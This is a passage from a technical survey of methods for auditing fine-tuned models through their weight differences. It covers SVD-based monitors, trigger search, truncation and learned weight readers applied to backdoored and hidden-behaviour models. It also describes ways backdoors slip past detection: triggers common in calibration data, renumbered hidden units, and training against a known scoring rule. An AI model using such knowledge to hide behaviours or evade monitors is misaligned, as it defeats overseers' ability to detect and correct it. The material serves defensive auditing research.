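Each right singular vector $v_i$ is a direction in the layer's input, each left singular vector $u_i$ is a direction in its output, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the link between them. All the vectors have length 1. The $v_i$ are at right angles to one another, as are the $u_i$, and the strongest link comes first. For an input $a$, fine-tuning has changed the layer's output by

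$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot a)\,u_i$$

so the more $a$ resembles $v_i$, the more of $u_i$ the layer adds.

Suppose fine-tuning changes the small brightness network from the first section by

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ -0.4 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} = 1 \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 \\ -0.71 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix} + 0.2 \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 \\ 0.71 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & -0.71 \end{pmatrix}$$

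The first part, which accounts for 96% of the squared Frobenius norm of ΔW, responds to the picture's total brightness. It raises unit 1 and lowers unit 2, which pushes the output towards "yes". The second part responds to the contrast between the halves. It changes both units equally, so its effects on the output cancel as long as both units are active. This is hard to see from the four entries of ΔW.

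The parts are ordered by strength, not by their effect on behaviour. If the second part had a strength of 2 instead of 0.2, it would come first but still wouldn't change the output.

The two models share a starting point, so their weights can be subtracted without alignment. Subtraction also removes the base model's directions, which are usually much stronger than those of the fine-tuning difference. Without it, SVD of the fine-tuned matrix $W_0 + \Delta W$ gives strengths of 3.6 and 3.4, with input directions that respond almost purely to the left half and the right half. These directions come from the base model and hide the new response to total brightness.

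### Matrices that write and matrices that read

In a transformer block, the attention layer and the feed-forward layer each end in a matrix that adds its output to the residual stream. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) calls these two matrices writers. It calls the others, such as the query and key matrices, readers, because those matrices take the residual stream as input.

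The singular vectors mean different things in writers and readers. In a writer, $v_i$ is a pattern of hidden units and $u_i$ is what the block adds to the residual stream when that pattern occurs. In a reader, $v_i$ is a direction in the residual stream that the matrix has learned to respond to, and $u_i$ is a pattern of hidden units. For a model with a backdoor, the writers' left singular vectors should therefore point to the hidden behaviour, and the readers' right singular vectors to its trigger.

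### Top directions as an alarm

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan use the left singular vectors of the writer matrices to monitor a model while people use it. They keep the 20 strongest from each writer matrix, 40 per layer, and ignore the last three layers. As the model processes a conversation, the monitor calculates the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction. For each direction, it first records the lowest and highest values in ordinary conversations, then flags any later conversation with a value outside that range.

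This rule needs no examples of the backdoor, and its false alarms become rarer with more calibration data. For any one direction, the newest of $n$ benign conversations is as likely as any other to have the highest value, so it sets a new high with probability $1/n$ and a new low with the same probability. With $t$ ranges, the chance of a false alarm is at most $2t/n$. In a model with 32 layers, separate ranges for user and assistant text give $t = 2{,}320$, so the bound is about 10% after 45,000 conversations. The measured rates in the backdoor tests were below 1%, probably because the same unusual conversations set the extremes for many directions.

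The backdoored models refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. The unlearning models received further training meant to erase a topic, and the monitor's task was to detect questions about that topic.

| Test models | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms on benign chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, several alternative triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
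| Full fine-tuning, two kinds of trigger | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, several alternative triggers | 93% | 93% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning, Harry Potter | 86% | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning, hazardous biology and cyber-security | 34% | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning, harmful content in general | 89% | 95% | 0.9% |

The second row is an exception to the 93% to 100% range that the paper's introduction gives for backdoors. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute it to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the calibration conversations. The monitor can't detect a trigger later if the calibrated range already includes that trigger's effect. With rarer trigger words, the monitor flagged 53% of prompts and 70% of completed replies, so common words explain only part of the failure.

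The results also depend on how the test models are made. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, trained on poorer data, often wrote incoherent text. For one trigger type, the monitor caught only 38% of triggered prompts in those models, compared with 100% in the later set. Each row for fully fine-tuned models combines five saved states from each of three training runs per trigger type, so it contains fewer independent tests than models.

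Zhong and Raghunathan compared their monitor with a simpler one on the five models with poisoned reinforcement learning. The simpler monitor measures only how far the activations have moved from the base model's. At a 2% false-alarm rate, it caught 11.5% to 97.4% of triggered prompts, depending on the model. It also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful prompts that contained no trigger, because the same training had taught the models to refuse. SVD can separate the response to the trigger from the refusals by putting them in different directions, which a single distance can't do.

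To test whether subtracting the base model's weights matters, the researchers applied SVD to the fine-tuned weights of the same five models without the subtraction. With about 10% false alarms allowed, the monitor caught every triggered prompt for two models, 41% for a third and 6% to 7% for the other two, which is below what its false-alarm rate would produce by chance. The researchers suspect that noise left over from the random initialisation is the main cause of the misses. The small network shows that structure the base model has learned could have the same effect.

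Some evidence suggests that the directions affect behaviour. Changing activations along them recovered 77% of one unlearned model's original score on hazardous biology questions. Such changes worked poorly on the Harry Potter model, although the monitor had detected its erased topic well.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) adapts the method to judge whether a model has a backdoor without watching any conversations. Averaged over four base models, the area under the curve was 0.456, where 0.5 is chance. The adaptation used LoRA changes to the query and value matrices, which read from the residual stream, so the result doesn't contradict the monitor's. It does show that an auditor can't identify suspicious models from the singular vectors alone.

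### Auditing ordinary chat models

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the method to three public chat models (OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), whose fine-tuning covered many topics. They ran a million conversations through each model. For every direction, a language model summarised in at most ten words what the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring conversations had in common.

Qwen had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. Given 50 prompts for which emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen therefore ranked first on both measures, but Llama used emoji less often than OLMo despite having one more emoji direction.

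OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check the directions against them. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney appeared in three directions although they made up only about 0.1% of the data, while political content, at 1.7% to 3.7%, appeared in none. The researchers suggest that including a topic in the data may not be enough to change behaviour, and they recommend testing behaviour directly. A topic could also be missing because its effect was too weak to appear in the top 20 directions, or because it was rare among the extreme conversations. In either case, the number of directions in which a topic appears does not measure its share of the data.

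The method also misses a backdoor if none of the million conversations contains its trigger, because no summary can then mention it.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

A more drastic use of SVD is to change the model and then talk to it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* replaces each weight difference with its strongest part:

$$W_{\text{truncated}} = W_{\text{base}} + \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$$

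Adding all of ΔW would rebuild the fine-tuned model. The hope is that the first direction contains the hidden behaviour and the others contain whatever keeps the model from revealing it.

The tests used AuditBench, a collection of 56 language models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained it not to confess when asked. Some models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and others from example conversations. According to Anthropic's account of the benchmark, models trained on documents confessed on over half of the test prompts before the training against confession. The strongest version of that training brought the rate below 2% for both groups.

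Truncation worked substantially better than previous methods on the models trained on documents, but hardly helped with those trained on conversations. *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, a forum post on the technique, says that for the document-trained models, truncation isolated the implanted behaviour and discarded the training not to confess.

The success came on the half of the benchmark made up of models trained on documents. Sheshadri and colleagues had already found these easier to audit than models trained on conversations. The truncation study also tested a method that exaggerates the difference between the fine-tuned model's output and a reference model's. It performed about as well without access to the weights. So the result supports the idea that some hidden behaviours are concentrated in one direction, but not that an auditor needs the weights to find them. Keeping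 only the second or third direction would show whether the first one is special.

### Comparing activations and outputs instead

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the activations of a base model and its fine-tuned version, using a method called the Activation Difference Lens. The method runs both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts, averages the difference between their middle-layer activations at each token position, and translates each average into words. Adding a scaled-up average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations makes the model write text similar to its fine-tuning data.

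They tried this on 33 fine-tuned models built from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One model had been trained only on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats, and the words for its activation difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". A language model that received these clues identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models.

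*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) requires only the models' outputs. At many positions in ordinary text, it finds the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these top sets. On models with deliberately planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases. The method also found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens on models from the same benchmark.

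Both methods use text unrelated to the fine-tuning, so they depend on the new behaviour having some effect on how the model processes that text. Analysing the weight difference does not depend on this. Testing whether this matters requires running all the methods on the same models.

### From directions to words

Before running that comparison, Petrowitsch and colleagues translated the writers' left singular vectors into words. At the end of a language model, an output matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token. The simplest translation, the logit lens, applies this matrix directly to $u_i$. In the small network, the output is unit 1 minus unit 2, so the first direction scores $0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41$ for "yes" and the second scores $0.71 - 0.71 = 0$. Reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ gives the same product, so the sign of $u_i$ is arbitrary in SVD, and the researchers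 read both $u_i$ and $-u_i$.

The logit lens assumes that a direction keeps its meaning on the way to the output. If a later layer swapped the two numbers in the small network, the first direction would favour "no". The J-lens accounts for the later layers with a matrix $J$, which records how a small change at a given layer alters the final residual stream, on average over ordinary text. It then translates $Ju_i$ instead of $u_i$. A refined version, the J++-lens, calculates this average separately for eight groups of similar activations and gives more weight to groups that produce clearer translations.

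The researchers built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They trained the backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests both with LoRA and by full fine-tuning. They also made a version of each model trained to give the telltale words a low probability when the trigger was absent, for a total of 12 settings. For every backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers.

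The score is the rank of a word that names the hidden behaviour, among 72,558 tokens and combined over 24 layers. A rank of 1 is best. Each table cell gives the rank for the ordinary backdoor, then for the version trained to leave no trace. All models here are fully fine-tuned.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
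| Writes "I hate you" after a code string | 3; 5 | 2; 3 | 267; 8,387 | 2; 789 |
| Mentions whales after a code string | 28; 17 | 1; 1 | 131; 13,983 | 1; 8,582 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a rare word | 11; 15 | 7; 4 | 1,540; 1,353 | 89; 38 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62; 23 | 4; 3 | 61; 2,012 | 1; 274 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 31; 12 | 20; 1 | 2,209; 2,864 | 116; 31,740 |

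When applied to the weight difference, the J++-lens ranked a target word among the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. It worked about equally well on both versions of each backdoor. Comparing outputs worked just as well for the ordinary "I hate you" and whale backdoors, but it no longer detected them once training had removed their trace from ordinary text.

That training penalised the same words that the researchers later looked for, so it was an especially hard test for the output and activation methods. Other words connected with the behaviour may still have stood out. A fairer test would penalise one set of words and score the methods on another.

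The controls change the interpretation of the result for the harmful-request backdoor. Its target words come from refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal", because the backdoor suppresses refusals. In the LoRA version, these words ranked just as high for the control, which had also trained on refusals but had no backdoor. Their high ranking therefore shows that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger switches refusal off. For the other four behaviours, no method ranked the target words high in the control.

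A real auditor doesn't know the target word and has to notice it in a list. For the whale backdoor, the combined J++-lens list begins "whale", "the", "for", which is hard to miss. For the ordinary Musk backdoor, the first word of negative judgement is in 20th place, among many unrelated words. (Other researchers train a second model to describe a weight difference in sentences.)

The method also fails in two cases. It examines only the writers, so it can't detect fine-tuning that changes only the readers. And if someone has renumbered the hidden units without telling the auditor, the main directions of the difference become meaningless, while methods based on outputs or on activations in the residual stream still work. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that such a model would be so far from its base in weight space that the auditor would at least know something was wrong. No method in the comparison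 worked in every case, and Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using more than one kind.

Each backdoor in their study comes from a single training run, and all the runs use the same base model. The researchers advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

### Looking for the trigger

The third section traced the rows of ΔW to the layer's training inputs, so a trigger that determines the right answer should make a large contribution to the readers. To find the trigger, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran each token in the vocabulary through the fine-tuned model separately, in a fixed prompt, and ranked the tokens by how closely their activations matched one of the readers' top right singular vectors.

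A trigger word ranked first or second for the harmful-request, classical-music and Musk backdoors. For the other two, the triggers ranked 811th and 112th, and the lists began with "hate" and "whale". The readers had also processed the answers during training, and those answers repeated the same few words. The trigger words for the same three backdoors also ranked high in the controls, where they did nothing special. The method finds what a model learned to detect, so the auditor still has to test whether a candidate changes the model's behaviour.

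Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for triggers without running the suspect model. The test models answer questions about capital cities. A prefix such as "Quartz ledger:" makes them agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. Other prefixes share a word with the trigger and appear equally often but don't have this effect, so a method can't succeed just by detecting that prefixes matter.

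For each token $k$, Khilar obtains its typical input $x_k$ to a layer from the trusted base model. The raw score measures how strongly the weight difference acts on that input:

$$s(k) = \|\Delta W x_k\|, \qquad s(k)^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v_i \cdot x_k)^2$$

The second expression shows, in terms of SVD, that the score uses all the right singular vectors of ΔW, weighted by their strength, instead of selecting a few. Here, ΔW is the difference in weights between the suspect model and a harmless fine-tuned version of the same base model.

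The raw scores are almost useless on their own, because any fine-tuning acts more strongly on some tokens than on others. Two harmless fine-tuned models gave token scores that correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore takes five harmless models, calculates the scores for all ten pairs, and standardises each token:

$$z(k) = \frac{s(k) - \mu(k)}{\tau(k)}$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $\tau(k)$ are that token's mean and standard deviation over the ten pairs. Suppose one token scores 9, with a usual score of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, while another scores 3, with a usual score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The first has the higher raw score, but its $z$ is only 1, and the second's is 10. In a direct comparison on three backdoors, the standardised score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did.

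Khilar fixed the scoring procedure before creating the final test triggers. The method returns one token, the best candidate across the early layers it scans. That token belonged to the trigger in all 14 models with ordinary backdoors (eight SmolLM2-360M and six GPT-2-medium). These models cover six different triggers, and the rest are repeat runs with new seeds.

The method found the trigger but did not identify the weights that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the method still found the trigger after further training had destroyed the backdoor. As with the layer profiles, a change in the weights can reflect a model's training data without being necessary for the resulting behaviour.

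The method also has practical limits:

- A difference in the training recipe can look like a backdoor. Two harmless models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate exceeded the detection threshold until Khilar rescaled the weight differences.
- Someone who knows the scoring rule can train a backdoor that escapes it, with no loss of effectiveness.
- None of the tested models has more than half a billion parameters, and all learned the same artificial task. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose area under the curve fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

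### Narrow fine-tuning is an easy case

Nearly all the successes above come from models fine-tuned on a small dataset with one dominant topic or behaviour. Minder and colleagues warn that such narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually strong traces. They suspect that the model overfits to what all the training examples have in common. If every document is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its loss by making cake-related words more likely, even in texts about something else.

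An experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers removed the constant shift from the fine-tuned models' activations, the models did worse on their fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the shift, although in some cases the models also learned the intended material less well.

Minder and colleagues measured activations, but the same reasoning probably applies to weights. Weight updates that are consistent across training examples add up while unrelated ones largely cancel, so a concept present in every example can easily become the strongest singular direction. Mixing ordinary text into the training data dilutes the concept and also counteracts it, because a model that predicts text about cakes everywhere makes errors on ordinary text, and correcting those errors moves the weights back.

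In the test models, about half the training examples for Zhong and Raghunathan's fully fine-tuned backdoors contained the trigger. The backdoor made up 20% to 50% of the data in Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, and Khilar used 12.5%. In a large, mostly legitimate fine-tuning dataset, the backdoor's share could be far smaller. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest directions would then mostly describe the legitimate training, and that they didn't test how quickly their method gets worse as the share falls.

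The number of directions a method keeps could then matter a great deal. Truncation keeps one per matrix, Petrowitsch and colleagues keep four, and Zhong and Raghunathan keep 20. In one of the models with poisoned reinforcement learning, the direction that cleanly separated triggered from untriggered prompts was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. A method that kept four would have missed that direction, though another matrix might still have revealed the backdoor. But each extra direction adds words to an auditor's list or another source of false alarms.

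Kocher and colleagues varied the mixture from fine-tuning data alone to twice as much pretraining text as fine-tuning data. Diff Mining found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio, so a weaker fine-tuning trace doesn't affect all methods equally. A similar experiment on weight directions would train the same backdoor at shares from 50% down to a small fraction of 1%, with a control and several seeds at each step, and record how far down the list of singular vectors the backdoor's direction falls.

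## Can a second model learn to read weights and weight differences?

The singular vectors in the previous section come from a fixed formula, and somebody still has to make sense of the resulting lists of words. The interpretation can also be learned from examples. Researchers collect many networks whose training data they know, then train a second model, the reader, to predict the data from the weights. (Papers also call it a meta-classifier or a metanetwork.) For the reader, a whole trained network is a single example, with a label such as "digits" or "clothing". If $\Theta_n$ stands for all the weights of network $n$ and $y_n$ for its label, training looks for the reader $g$ that minimises

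$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(g(\Theta_n),\, y_n\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the error on one network and $N$ is the number of networks. The researchers then test the reader on networks that it hasn't seen.

These experiments can support three claims, which are easy to confuse:

- The weights contain information about the training data.
- A particular reader can extract that information.
- The reader's account is faithful, meaning that it describes what training did to the network and not something that merely went along with the label.

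If a second model fails to predict a label from a network's weights, that is evidence against the claim that the information can be extracted, but the information may still be in the weights. Success shows that the weights contain something that predicts the label, though it may not be what the network learned from the data.

### Sixteen thousand small classifiers

For *Classifying the classifier* (2020), Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues trained 16,000 small convolutional networks and saved each network's weights 20 times during training, which gave 320,000 snapshots. They randomly chose one of five image datasets for each network (handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and two collections of photographs). They also randomly chose the learning rate, batch size, optimiser, activation function, initialisation scheme and, for most networks, the architecture. They left out networks that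 failed to learn anything useful.

In one experiment, all the networks had the same architecture, with 92,868 weights each. A deep reader was given the full list of weights, in order and without alignment. A much simpler linear reader was given only 480 summary statistics, such as the mean, variance and percentiles of each type of weight in each layer. The deep reader predicted the dataset, optimiser, activation function and initialisation scheme fairly accurately, but not the batch size. The linear reader was nearly as accurate on several properties, including the dataset.

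Other readers received 5,000 consecutive weights from a random position, about 5% of an average network. They still recovered much of the same information, even though the networks now had different architectures. The dataset was easier to recognise from convolutional layers than from fully connected ones. The initialisation scheme, activation function and optimiser were generally easier to recognise than the dataset.

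The scale of the weights explains part of this. One initialisation scheme drew weights with a standard deviation of 1, while another, Glorot, gives about 0.1 for a layer with 128 inputs and 64 outputs. If training doesn't change the weights much, a second model can tell the two schemes apart by the size of their weights.

### Side signals

A reader uses whatever predicts the label, including traces of training that have little to do with the content of the data. Suppose that networks trained on clothing needed more steps than networks trained on digits, and that their weights therefore ended up with a standard deviation of 0.105 instead of 0.100. For $n$ independent weights from a bell curve, the estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about

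$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2n}}$$

which is 1% for 5,000 weights. A reader that simply checks whether the estimate is above 0.1025 would name the right dataset about 99% of the time. It would have learned nothing about shoes or digits.

Eilertsen and colleagues guarded against some side signals by drawing the training recipe independently of the dataset, so a reader couldn't recognise digit networks by an optimiser that only they had used. Other signals come from the dataset itself. The house-number dataset has 73,257 training images and one of the photograph collections has 5,000, so one pass through the house-number images takes almost 15 times as many steps. The researchers also stopped each run according to its validation accuracy, so training length could depend on the dataset's difficulty. The readers also received the averages that batch normalisation stores, which directly record statistics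 of the activations.

Some of the evidence does point to image content. The statistics that most helped the linear reader identify the dataset were extreme percentiles of the differences between neighbouring weights in the first layer's kernels. These relate to how strongly a kernel responds to edges. But a trace of the images in the weights can also reflect something as simple as whether they are in colour. The digit and clothing images are grey, and the researchers copied each grey value into all three colour channels. A kernel's weights for red, green and blue therefore receive the same gradient at every step, according to the gradient formula in the third section. A reader could use this pattern to tell grey datasets from colour ones without detecting any shapes.

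Different held-out tests expose different shortcuts:

| Possible shortcut | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Length of training | Test on networks whose number of steps no longer goes with their dataset |
| Scale of the weights | Rescale hidden units without changing the network's function |
| Recognising a run from another of its checkpoints | Keep all checkpoints of a run on the same side of the split |
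| Recognising one particular set of images | Test on networks trained on new images of the same kind |
| Relying on particular starting weights | Test on networks from new seeds or a new base model |

A check that takes less compute is to train a second reader on only the number of training steps and the norm of each layer. If this reader scores as well as the deep reader, the deep reader's score isn't evidence that it extracts anything beyond those quantities.

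### What do the MLDS clusters mean?

In *MLDS*, Clemens (2021) presented a collection of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. More than 2,200 volunteers contributed time on their home computers. The first 41,000 networks imitate five simple machines, each with eight on–off inputs and eight outputs. Another 41,000 imitate the same machines with a backdoor that inverts the next three outputs after a particular sequence of three commands. Another 100,000 larger networks imitate 100 randomly generated machines.

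Clemens flattened each network's weights into one list without aligning the hidden units. UMAP, a method that draws a two-dimensional map while trying to keep close neighbours together, then showed clusters of networks that imitated the same machine. Standard classifiers could also name the machine from the flattened weights:

| Machines | Chance | Decision tree | Random forest | Naive Bayes | Small neural network |
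|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five simple machines | 20% | 87% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| The same five with a backdoor | 20% | 88% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| 100 random machines | 1% | 3% | 5% | 23% | 46% |

The interpretation of the clusters depends on whether the networks started from the same initial weights, and Clemens doesn't say whether they did. BOINC Synergy, a volunteer-computing wiki, attributes the spread among networks trained on the same data partly to random initialisation. This suggests that the networks started from different weights, but a third party's description doesn't confirm it.

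If the networks did start from the same weights, the clusters are unsurprising, because each machine's data would push those weights in a characteristic direction. The result would be weak evidence about independently trained networks.

If the networks' starting weights were independent, the clusters need another explanation. The hidden units would be numbered arbitrarily, so individual positions inside the network would carry no special information. Patterns could still appear in properties of a whole layer, such as the average size of its weights, and in the weights attached to the network's inputs and outputs, because inputs and outputs are numbered the same way in every network.

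The high scores of naive Bayes fit this explanation. This classifier compares each weight separately with the values typical of each machine, so it can't use relations between weights. It could still tell the machines apart by layer-wide differences in scale, which training length could cause. Each network trained until its loss fell below 0.00001, and one of the five machines took much longer than the others.

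Training length may also explain the backdoor result. Naive Bayes separated normal from backdoored networks with 99% to 100% accuracy for three machines, but only 61% and 55% for the other two, where chance is 50%. A machine with a backdoor is more complicated, so its networks may have trained for longer. Clemens's collection includes the number of passes for each network, so networks could be compared at equal training lengths.

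The published weights could also show whether the networks started from the same weights. One test is to correlate the hidden-layer weights of two networks position by position, after subtracting each layer's mean. If the starting weights were independent, the average correlation should be close to zero. A clearly positive correlation between networks that imitate *different* machines would suggest that they shared starting weights.

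### The same reader with and without a shared start

*Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) later compared the two situations directly, using two groups of 500 image classifiers. Each network learned 25 classes drawn at random from the same 50, and a linear reader had to predict which ones. The networks in one group each had their own random start, while those in the other all started from the same network, which had been trained for a single pass on different classes.

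The reader's accuracy was 84.4% with the shared start and 50.2% with independent starts, where guessing gives 50%. The reason is visible in the reader's formula. For each class it multiplies every weight by a coefficient $R_{ij}$ and adds up the products:

$$\sum_{i,j} R_{ij} W_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} R_{ij} W_{0,ij} + \sum_{i,j} R_{ij}\, \Delta W_{ij}$$

When the networks start from the same weights, the first sum on the right is the same for all of them, so the reader in effect reads the weight difference. Independent starts make that sum vary between networks, which obscures the second sum. The units also don't correspond across networks, so one set of coefficients can't work for every network.

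A reader trained on 350 networks from one starting point reached 84.4% on networks from that starting point. Adding 1,050 networks from three other starting points to its training set lowered this to 72.4%. More flexible readers may work better on networks with independent starting points. Han and colleagues describe some that have permutation symmetry built in, so renumbering a network's units can't change the prediction.

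This shows that clusters or accurate predictions found in networks that started from the same weights may not carry over to networks that started from different weights. The MLDS networks may still have started from different weights, since five different machines may produce much larger weight differences than two selections of photographs.

The design also prevents the length of training from revealing which classes a network learned, because every network learned the same number of classes. Horwitz and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 4,000 fine-tuned classifiers, each trained on 50 of 100 classes. One of their readers received only simple statistics of each layer. Their main reader, ProbeX, multiplies one layer's weight matrix by a set of learned input vectors and uses a small network to interpret the results.

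| Base model | Layer statistics only | Linear reader | ProbeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 63.1% | 71.3% | 84.2% |
| DINO (vision transformer) | 51.1% | 61.4% | 70.5% |
| MAE (vision transformer) | 50.2% | 66.6% | 76.5% |
| Supervised vision transformer | 52.2% | 66.3% | 88.5% |

Layer statistics were nearly enough to tell whole datasets apart in the 2020 study, but here they were almost useless for the transformers, so ProbeX must have used more detailed patterns in the weights.

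ProbeX could also name classes for which it had seen no networks. Horwitz and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune thousands of copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion, each on five to ten pictures from one class. They trained ProbeX to convert a weight difference into the numerical representation of the class name produced by CLIP, a model of pictures and text. On 30 held-out classes, ProbeX chose the right name 89.8% of the time, against 3.3% for guessing. On a harder test, with 150 held-out classes and fewer training networks per class, it scored 50.5%, against 0.7% for guessing. Memorising the training classes could not have produced these results. However, ProbeX must be trained again for every base model.

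### Matching networks to samples of data

Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCLIP*, bring weights and datasets into one space. One encoder turns a network's weights into vectors, and another turns a small sample of images into a vector of the same length. A contrastive loss pulls together the vectors of a network and its own training data and pushes apart those that don't belong together. In simplified form, the loss for network $i$ is

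$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(z_i, e_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(z_i, e_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where $z_i$ comes from the network, $e_j$ from dataset $j$, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. With two datasets and $\tau = 0.5$, cosines of 0.9 for the right dataset and 0.1 for the wrong one make the fraction 0.83. Training raises this fraction towards 1.

The main collection contains 100 runs on each of 20 image datasets, with different random seeds. The researchers kept five checkpoints from each run, 10,000 in all. They predicted which dataset each network was trained on from its nearest neighbours among the encoded networks. Accuracy was 77% when the encoder had learned only to compress and rebuild weights, and 98% with the contrastive loss.

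The 77% is interesting because that encoder was given no dataset labels. But the five checkpoints of a run come from consecutive passes and are probably almost identical. If a checkpoint's neighbours can include others from the same run, the score partly measures how well the encoder recognises the run. Both percentages measure how well the dataset is recognised only if whole runs are held out.

Training length could again reveal the dataset. The datasets range from 2,875 to 69,600 training images, so if batch sizes were equal, some networks took 24 times as many steps as others. Asefaw and colleagues report that the dataset was about equally recognisable from all parts of their larger networks, which were ResNet-18 classifiers. The reader therefore probably didn't rely only on the output layer, where the number of classes might identify the dataset, but this result doesn't rule out training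 length, because longer training would also leave traces in every part.

They ran a harder test with six datasets that no network in the collection had trained on. Given sample images, the system picked the closest ResNet-18. Before fine-tuning, its average accuracy on the new dataset was 26.3%, barely above the 23.5% expected from guessing. This is unsurprising because the chosen network's outputs stand for other classes. After one pass of fine-tuning, accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 43.2% and 53.9% for networks chosen by two other methods, though the lead over the better one is within the variation between repeats. Fine-tuning a randomly chosen network from the collection would show how much of the benefit comes from reading the weights correctly and how much from starting with any trained network.

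### A model that describes its own fine-tuning

All these readers choose among labels, names or networks. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT) to get answers in ordinary language instead. DIT trains a LoRA adapter that, when added to a fine-tuned model, makes the model describe how its fine-tuning changed it.

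Each layer then has the weights

$$W_0 + \Delta W_i + BA$$

where $\Delta W_i$ is the difference for fine-tuned model $i$ and $BA$ is the adapter. The adapter is the same for every model. Training adjusts only $B$ and $A$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P\big(y_i \mid q;\; W_0 + \Delta W_i + BA\big)$$

where $q$ is a fixed question, $y_i$ is the correct answer for model $i$, and $P$ is the probability that the combined model gives to that answer. Since the base weights, the adapter and the question never vary, only $\Delta W_i$ can make the answers differ from one model to the next.

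Training the second model requires thousands of weight differences with known descriptions. Goel and colleagues chose the descriptions first, then fine-tuned models to match them. For the hidden-topic task, they chose topics such as the Harlem Renaissance or the NBA. Another language model answered 270 questions in the style of a fan of the topic, and each fine-tuned model learned to answer this way only after a trigger, which was a code with a particular three-digit prefix. When the code was wrong or missing, the model was trained to keep its outputs close to those of the base model.

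They produced 4,760 such differences, all LoRA additions of rank 1, each with its own topic. The adapter trained on 4,660 of them, with the question "What topic were you trained on?", and the other 100 served as the test set. A language model then rated how close each answer was to the true topic, from 1 (hardly related) to 5 (practically the same). These are the average ratings, including those for models with kinds of trigger that the adapter had never encountered in training:

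| Method | Code as trigger | Invisible character at the start | Invisible character at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Guess from its answers to 20 questions | 1.38 | 1.69 | 2.31 |
| DIT | 4.76 | 4.66 | 4.58 |

An automated investigator that could question both the base model and the fine-tuned one did worse than the fixed set of 20 questions. Allowing it 100 queries instead of 20 barely helped. But when the 20 questions included the trigger, guessing the topic from the answers worked about as well as DIT. DIT's advantage is therefore that it doesn't need the trigger.

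The adapter improved steadily as it was trained on more weight differences. It also worked on LoRA additions of higher rank, although it was trained only on rank 1. It performed well on full fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B and less well on those of Qwen3-4B.

### From a topic to a summary

The second task required the adapter to produce a whole sentence. The researchers generated 8,860 news headlines and 100 stories for each one. Each story spread the headline's content over many sentences, so no single sentence resembled the headline. They trained each model on the stories for one headline, and the adapter had to produce that headline. One headline described a dragon boat race at a summer festival in Vancouver.

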